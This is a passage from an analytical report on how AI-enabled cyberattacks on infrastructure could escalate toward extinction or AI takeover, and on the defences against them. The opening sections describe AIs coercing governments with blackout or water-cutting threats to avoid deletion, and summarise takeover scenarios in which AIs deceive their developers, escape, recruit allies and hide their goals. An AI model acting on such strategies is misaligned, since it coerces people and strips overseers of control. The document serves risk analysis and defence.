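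An AI system needs only its own electricity supply, so one whose computers ran in one country could threaten another country's grid at little risk to itself, provided its spare parts didn't come from there. Threats of short blackouts would be more credible than threats of long ones, because a data centre with a few days of generator fuel could keep running through an outage that endangered hospital patients within hours. Some computers need water for cooling, and the people who maintain them need it to live, but a system could still cut off the water to a city where none of those people lived.

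A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this for nuclear weapons. No sane government would deliberately start a war that would destroy it, but it can take steps that make the war somewhat more likely, and its enemy may back down to avoid the risk. An AI could do the same by interfering with a power grid that it and people both depend on, in ways that might get out of hand. People would also have good reason to believe a threat from an AI that expected them to delete it if they refused its demands, because it would have less to lose by carrying out the threat.

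Such threats could win only limited concessions. If a government believed there was a 5 percent chance that an AI would cause a $100 billion blackout, the expected loss would be $5 billion. The government might well pay $1 billion to avoid that risk, just as Colonial Pipeline's owners paid a much smaller ransom. It would be far less willing to give up control permanently, because that would be a greater loss than any one blackout and would leave it exposed to the next demand.

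Making a threat would also alert people to an enemy that most of them might have regarded as a useful product. They would look for the AI's computers, and crews would start preparing to run infrastructure by hand. An AI that still depended on people would lose a great deal from this, so threatening infrastructure is probably more useful for defending a position it has already won than for winning one. No one has reported an AI making such a threat.

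### Three accounts of the time in between

Writers who expect an AI takeover have described how AI systems might get through the period when they still needed people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could win by numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for

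10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

which is enough for 300 million copies working for a year each. That equals about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems need somewhere safe to run because people could unplug them. They recruit human allies through deception, threats and sincere promises of good treatment later, and the allies rent property and servers in their own names. Or the systems deceive the company that owns their computers into believing they are still doing its work. In time they have a base that people hesitate to attack, just as they hesitate to attack some quite small countries. The AI systems might openly seek independence, but outsiders could still be unsure how dangerous they were.

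*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has two endings. In the worse one, AI systems with hidden goals become the most trusted advisers of the American and Chinese governments. The governments help them build a robot economy because it brings wealth and military strength. The AI systems kill people only when robots can take their place. Cotra cites the scenario as an example of AI systems becoming self-sufficient partly by secretly manipulating people.

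In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a scenario in which an AI escapes from its developers, gets people to work for it, and secretly causes an epidemic that weakens humanity but leaves industry intact. Societies then turn to AI and robots to replace the lost workers. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what might happen, and expect that a real superintelligence would find a more effective plan.

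In all three accounts, AI systems gain decisive power first and could kill everyone only later, so none of them depends on AI being self-sufficient at the start. They differ in what people know. In *AI 2027*, governments cooperate gladly because they have misjudged the AI's goals. In the book, hardly anyone knows there is an enemy. In Karnofsky's version, the takeover can continue even after people discover it, because by then they expect to lose too much by attacking the base.

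Each account also has its own weakness. The governments in *AI 2027* must keep trusting their advisers for years, although each has a rival watching for signs of trouble. The AI in the book must do just enough damage, since a slightly worse epidemic might close the power stations and chip factories it needs. Karnofsky's base has to get its chips and spare parts from an economy it is preparing to fight. Karnofsky also assumes that AI systems all over the world want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. That is a reasonable way to examine whether they would win, but it leaves open whether they would try. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did work together, but they all came from one company.

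### Strikes and switches

The best evidence that workers can defeat a takeover is the failure of the Kapp Putsch. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and the elected government fled. Its supporters called a general strike, which about 12 million people joined. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, and officials refused to carry out orders. The new rulers gave up after four days because, although they were armed, they couldn't run the country without the cooperation of workers and officials.

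An AI that needed tens of millions of people would be even more vulnerable to such a strike than the soldiers were, because the soldiers could survive a power cut. Governments could also turn off data centres, which are large, few and hard to hide. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders through an earpiece. If people knew what was happening and acted together, they would probably win.

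Those conditions are hard to meet. Berliners knew on the first morning that soldiers had taken over, and they had a government to return to. If an AI gained power by giving good advice, as it does in *AI 2027*, there might be no obvious moment when it took control. Turning off the data centres would also cut off the banks, hospitals and armies that had come to depend on them. Each government might wait for others to go first, for fear of falling behind a rival that kept its AI running.

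The people an AI needs have bargaining power, but the rest of humanity benefits from it only if those people insist. A few thousand technicians living in comfort might accept the arrangement, much as well-paid guards have stayed loyal to unpopular rulers. The fewer technicians there were, the easier it would be to buy their loyalty.

### When control would become permanent

Human disempowerment could last a long time while AI systems still depended on people, but it would be hard to call it permanent, because the workers would still have a way to end it. For it to be permanent before AI systems became self-sufficient, something would have to stop the workers from ever doing so, through generations of changing circumstances. Constant surveillance through the cameras they wore might do that, but no ruler has yet managed it.

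The sooner machines could replace human workers, the less time AI systems would have to keep control while still depending on people. Suppose that each year after a takeover there was a 5 percent chance of a strike or revolt that restored human control. AI systems would then have a 60 percent chance of keeping control for ten years, but only an 8 percent chance of keeping it for fifty. If Cotra is right about how soon machines could do the work, even fragile control might well last until nobody could reverse it. If Lee's median of fifty years is right, people would have many more chances to regain control.

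People could lose control before AI systems were self-sufficient, but the loss would most likely become permanent only when human labour was no longer needed. The last good opportunity to prevent it might come much earlier, while the AI systems still looked obedient and a strike would seem absurd.

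## How likely is the whole sequence, and what could interrupt it?

Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a cyberattack on infrastructure will lead to extinction or another permanent loss. Investors and officials have forecast severe attacks, and AI researchers have forecast extinction from AI, but no published survey seems to cover extinction that begins with a cyberattack separately. Infrastructure failure alone looks very unlikely to cause such a loss, because many things would have to go wrong. People could interrupt the sequence at almost every step, and several of the best defences work whether the attacker is a person or an AI system.

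### Forecasts of a severe attack

The most quoted estimate is a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" in the year after 13 November 2026. It comes from *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026), published by Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, which said it was investing on that basis. Attar and Habib compiled a history of cyber incidents that shows rapid growth, but they don't define "economically destabilizing" or show how they calculated the figure. The term might mean a $10 billion attack, the size van der Merwe suggests as a warning threshold, or something far larger.

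An investor can also have good reason to insure against a large loss without knowing its exact probability. If the chance of such an attack were one in three each year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one within three years would be about 70 percent. A year without an attack would not refute the forecast, because the forecast implies a two in three chance of such a year.

Other warnings come without a probability. After the attack on French supermarkets in October, Andreas Stuhlmüller, head of the AI company Elicit, said it was plausible that AI-powered attacks would target power, finance, the internet or water within a year. Tom's Guide calls this a prediction, not an established forecast, and says he presented no evidence for the date. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI executives were preparing for the aftermath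 of a major attack. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reported that several industry insiders thought one could come within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who all expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The best case these leaders described was regular outages and small scares, such as a day without flights or access to a bank. VandeHei and Allen say they are not making a forecast. The leaders' agreement is also weaker evidence than 50 independent opinions would be, because they hear many of the same briefings and some sell protection. *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, relays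 a more reassuring point from Axios, that the United States has thousands of utilities and no single switch for its grid, so even a successful attack would probably stay regional.

In a World Economic Forum poll, "cyber insecurity" ranked sixth among global risks over the next two years, according to The Jakarta Post's *Fridge hacks and finance attacks flag AI insecurity* (2026). The ranking suggests that the worry is widespread, but it doesn't measure probability, and even the top-ranked risk may be unlikely.

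### Forecasts of extinction

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, but asked only some of them each question about extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events, estimated the risks to humanity up to 2100.

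| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
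| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |

The first two rows show how rough these numbers are. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second event can't be more likely than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the wording evidently affected what they considered. The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent in similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, even though AI changed greatly in between.

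The tournament's experts and superforecasters seem to have disagreed mainly about whether the smaller catastrophe would happen, and to have had similar views on how often it would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of the smaller catastrophe gives 25 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. This calculation is crude, because a group's two medians may come from different people. For the chance that a power failure would end in extinction, even 18 percent would be much too high, since many people already live without electricity.

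The superforecasters' low estimates deserve some weight, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In Scientific American, Vermeer says that forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 often fall between 0 and 10 percent, and doubts that such predictions help anyone make policy or reduce the risk.

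The surveys give only an upper limit on the probability of extinction by the cyber route. Someone who gives AI a 3 percent chance of causing extinction can't consistently give a higher chance to AI-caused extinction that begins with a cyberattack. Multiplying Bridgewater's one in three by a survey's 5 percent wouldn't give a valid estimate either, because the 5 percent includes catastrophes that involve no attack on infrastructure.

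### Multiplying the steps

The usual way to estimate a sequence is to multiply the probability of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(all steps) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Invented chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-enabled attack badly disrupts one country's infrastructure | 50% | 50% |
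| The disruption spreads to many countries | 10% | 5% |
| People can't restore services for months | 10% | 0.5% |
| The harm reaches civilization scale | 20% | 0.1% |
| The loss is permanent | 5% | 0.005% |

The result is one in 20,000. If spare equipment and manual controls cut the probability of the third step from 10 percent to 5 percent, the result falls to one in 40,000. Halving the probability of any other step would have the same effect, while cutting the first from 50 percent to 45 percent would reduce the result by only a tenth. The result falls by the same fraction as the step's probability, so the most likely step isn't necessarily the best one to work on.

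The result looks more precise than it is. If the first figure is right but each of the other four could be three times too high or too low, the probability could be anywhere from about one in 1.6 million to one in 250.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover by 2070. He gave a 65 percent chance that people would be able to build capable enough AI agents, 80 percent that they would have strong incentives to do so, and 40 percent that safe agents would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. He then gave 65 percent that some of the dangerous agents would seek power in harmful ways, 40 percent that they would disempower almost everyone, and 95 percent that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent, though he later raised his estimate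 to more than 10 percent.

One mistake is to treat linked events as independent. Suppose a country has ten regions, each with a 10 percent chance of failing to restore power within a month. If their failures were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would be one in 10 billion. But if there is a 1 percent chance that all ten need the same unavailable part, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 percent, which is 100 million times as high.

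The same thing can happen between steps. The third step is about outages that have already spread to many countries, which may have no crews or equipment to lend one another. Someone who judges that step by ordinary blackouts, almost all of which crews repair, might give it too low a probability. But a disaster that size would also get attention and money that an ordinary blackout would not, which could make the third step less likely.

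The other mistake is to forget that several routes can lead to the same end. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the infrastructure route has a 0.005 percent chance, repeated smaller shocks 0.01 percent, escalation to a deadlier threat 0.05 percent, and AI takeover 1 percent. If no catastrophe is counted twice, the total is 1.065 percent. Making the grid perfectly safe would then remove less than half a percent of the total risk, unless it also blocked some of the other routes. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that path, but any claim about overall risk must also account for alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

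### Keeping capable agents out of more hands

The earliest chance to interrupt the sequence is before an attacker has the tools. Dubber and Lazar want governments to avoid leaking stolen hacking tools and to stop giving capable attack agents to proxy groups, which may be careless with them. They also want researchers to consider the risks before publishing the weights of models that can break into networks on their own. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

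The leak of American hacking tools before WannaCry is good evidence that secrecy matters. But these measures can only delay the spread of models that many companies can build. The attackers who used ARTEX mostly relied on cheap models, and Haigh expects freely available ones to match GPT-6 Astra in 2027.

Dubber and Lazar do not think an international ban would be enough. Attack software is cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't show inspectors the flaws it has found without making them useless. Leaked code can also spread in a way that nuclear material can't. They argue that a ban would not stop rogue states or criminals and might make defenders complacent. These are good reasons not to rely on a ban, but they don't justify rejecting one completely, because a ban that only some states obeyed could still reduce the number of agents that might escape.

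### Finding and repairing flaws first

AI companies have given selected defenders early access to their best models so that the defenders can repair important software while attackers still have weaker models. The programmes are Anthropic's Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind. Attar and Habib report that defenders have found flaws at an unprecedented rate, but the number of flaws attackers exploited before a fix existed has roughly doubled since capable open models came out.

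A 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, showed that AI can also write the repairs. The finalists' systems found 77 percent and repaired 61 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. But Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security suggests in War on the Rocks' *Beneath the Surface* that AI might improve faster at tasks that favour attackers, such as exploiting a flaw, because success is obvious. A repair is harder to check, since it has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else.

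A software fix protects only the systems where someone has installed it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is in the rest. According to Attar and Habib, the average time between disclosure and exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. If a company installed updates every 30 days and new ones came out at random times, 63 percent of them would go uninstalled for more than 11 days. Many industrial plants wait longer, because installing an update can mean stopping the machinery. Much of the internet also runs on free software maintained by volunteers, who may have nobody to review large numbers of AI-generated bug reports.

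Installing everything at once can also cause outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. VandeHei and Allen attribute most of November's American outages to efforts to make systems more secure, but the companies' published explanations only weakly support this.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

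G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens, but nobody can calculate that gap because neither has an agreed unit. There may still be enough control as the gap widens, and the gap may already be dangerous even if it stays the same.

For attacks that get through, Dubber and Lazar propose monitoring that learns how a plant normally behaves and reports anything unusual, instead of looking only for known malicious software. False alarms could be a serious problem. A monitor that checked a million events a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms daily, more than most water companies could investigate. Defenders could also use decoys to lure an agent's copies into isolated machines, or feed the agent corrupted data to make it less effective. Luring agents with decoys is realistic, because Amazon's decoys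 have already recorded ARTEX agents at work.

### Limits on what software can do

An attacker who gets into an office network may still be unable to reach the machinery. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate sections, with strict controls on what passes between them, so that someone who reaches a water plant's controls can't move on to the power supply. A strong form of this is a one-way link, which lets readings out of a plant but lets no commands in. Weaker barriers may not stop AI agents, since Claude Mythos Preview sometimes crossed from office computers to the industrial controls in AISI's simulated plant. Even complete isolation can fail, as when Stuxnet reached Iranian machines that had no internet connection.

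Mechanical protection is harder to defeat remotely. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands a computer sends to the pumps. It can't keep the water running, but it can prevent damage that would take months to rebuild, so that staff only have to reverse a shutdown.

AI systems that companies install themselves are a different problem, because they may already have permission to operate the equipment. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised against letting language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment. An operator can let an AI recommend a change but require a person to carry it out, which helps only if that person has the time and knowledge to refuse. These limits will probably get harder to keep as AI improves, because human approval will look more like an unnecessary expense.

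Tests of AI agents need similar limits. Stricter isolation would have prevented some of the 2026 attacks on outside organisations, but it would not have reduced the agents' tendency to attack.

### Working by hand and restarting the grid

If attackers do stop the machinery, Dubber and Lazar want staff to be able to run it locally. They also want backups that don't depend on digital networks, such as paper records, manual signals and offline recovery instructions. They acknowledge that little of this is new, and say companies often neglect it because of cost and misplaced confidence.

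The evidence for working by hand is better than for most of the other measures. It worked in Ukraine in 2015 and at many American water plants in July 2026. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some factories kept going with paper orders, and retired employees came back to help.

If the whole grid goes down, operators also have to restart power stations without outside electricity. They rely on a few generators that can start by themselves and then supply the next station. The emergency that brings down the grid can also disable these generators. In February 2021, a freeze brought the Texas grid within minutes of collapse, and federal investigators later found that most of the generators meant for a restart had suffered problems. A cyberattack could also affect several of these generators if they used the same software.

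In 2018, DARPA had utility crews practise restarting a small grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. The crews could restore power, but the hackers set them back. A similar contest would decide whether a large blackout lasted a day or a week. But this was an exercise on a tiny grid, and the crews knew about it in advance.

Spare equipment matters most when an attack has done physical damage. American power companies have shared spare transformers through an industry scheme since 2006. The scheme works well if a few companies lose equipment, but it would help much less if all of them needed the same spares at once.

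### Food, water and medicine

European governments have asked households to keep enough supplies to manage alone for at least 72 hours. *Паника в Европа и тежки предупреждения към хората*, from Bulgaria's Стандарт, reports that some countries recommend a week's supplies and Germany recommends up to ten days. Hadja Lahbib, the European commissioner for crisis management, said that Europe could "no longer rely on ad hoc reactions", according to Fortune (2025). Stuhlmüller recommends two weeks of food and at least 14 gallons of water per person.

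Three days' supplies would last less than half of a week-long blackout, but they would let emergency services take the first deliveries to people who had none. Most of the known deaths in recent blackouts, though, were not from hunger or thirst. People who use breathing machines need batteries, hospitals need fuel for their generators, and anyone with a portable generator needs to keep it outdoors.

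Only governments and large companies can prepare for an outage that lasts months. Switzerland requires importers to hold several months' supply of staple foods, and Finland keeps at least six months' grain. Grain is of little use in a city without water, so water pumps with their own power supply may save more lives at first. These preparations probably won't decide whether any humans survive, since some people don't depend on cities, but they could stop a long blackout from becoming a famine and give engineers more time to restore power.

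### Separating nuclear command

An attack that spread into nuclear command could cause far more deaths than the blackout. Keeping command networks off the public internet prevents some accidents but doesn't solve the problem Acton describes, because an enemy in a conventional war may deliberately attack satellites that also serve nuclear forces.

The United States is separating one such system. Its current protected communications satellites carry both nuclear and conventional messages, and the Space Force is developing separate satellites for the two. An enemy could then attack the conventional ones without appearing to prepare a nuclear strike. But separation could also make conventional attacks more likely, because an enemy might hesitate to attack a shared satellite for fear of nuclear war. Separation is also expensive and takes years, and other nuclear powers may not do the same.

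Governments could promise not to hack one another's nuclear command systems. The promise would be almost impossible to verify, for the reason Dubber and Lazar give when discussing a ban on attack agents. It might still restrain a government that feared being misunderstood, but it would not restrain an AI agent acting without orders.

### Human attackers and AI attackers

The measures that work later in the sequence depend least on who the attacker is.

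| Measure | Against people using AI | Against AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Manual controls, spare parts and restart plans | Yes | Yes |
| Food, water and medical supplies | Yes | Yes |
| Separate nuclear command systems | Yes | Yes |
| Checking who uses a powerful model | Yes, but not if they run an open model | No |
| Threatening retaliation | Mainly against states | Little |
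| Limiting what an AI agent can reach | Only if they depend on that agent | Yes |
| Switching off the company's computers | Only if they use that company's model | Yes, if it has not copied itself elsewhere |

Manual controls, spare parts, restart plans and emergency supplies also help after storms and accidents, so they are worth paying for even if AI never threatens humanity. Vermeer's recommendations on nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases and pandemics also have benefits that don't depend on a threat from AI.

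Manual controls would protect people less against an AI that could persuade or threaten the staff. They would also matter less once machines did most of the work, which Cotra expects much sooner than Lee does.

### Shutting down the internet

If an AI had already copied itself around the world, governments might consider more desperate measures. Vermeer studied three in RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. He found that governments could not count on any of them and that each could do great harm. The explosions would destroy equipment that people need, and an AI powerful enough to defeat the rogue one might itself get out of control.

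No single person or organisation can shut down the whole internet, because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. To shut it down, governments would have to persuade or force the networks' owners, including those in rival countries, to act together. Even then, copies of the AI could keep running in data centres that still had power, and could resume communicating as soon as someone reconnected them.

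Meanwhile, the shutdown would cause much of the damage people had feared from the attack. In July 2022, an error during an update took down the network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, for about a day. More than 12 million customers lost service, debit payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. Rogers' engineers had trouble coordinating the repair because they relied on the same network. A worldwide shutdown would cause these problems everywhere, and governments would need a way to communicate without the affected networks to agree on when to end it.

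Some American politicians from both parties want advanced AI systems to have a kill switch, though NDTV reports that experts doubt that shutting down every AI system would be practical. Switching off one company's data centres would be much easier and do far less damage, but this would have to happen before the AI spread elsewhere. At that point, the evidence of danger might still be weak, and the company would have the most to lose from a false alarm.
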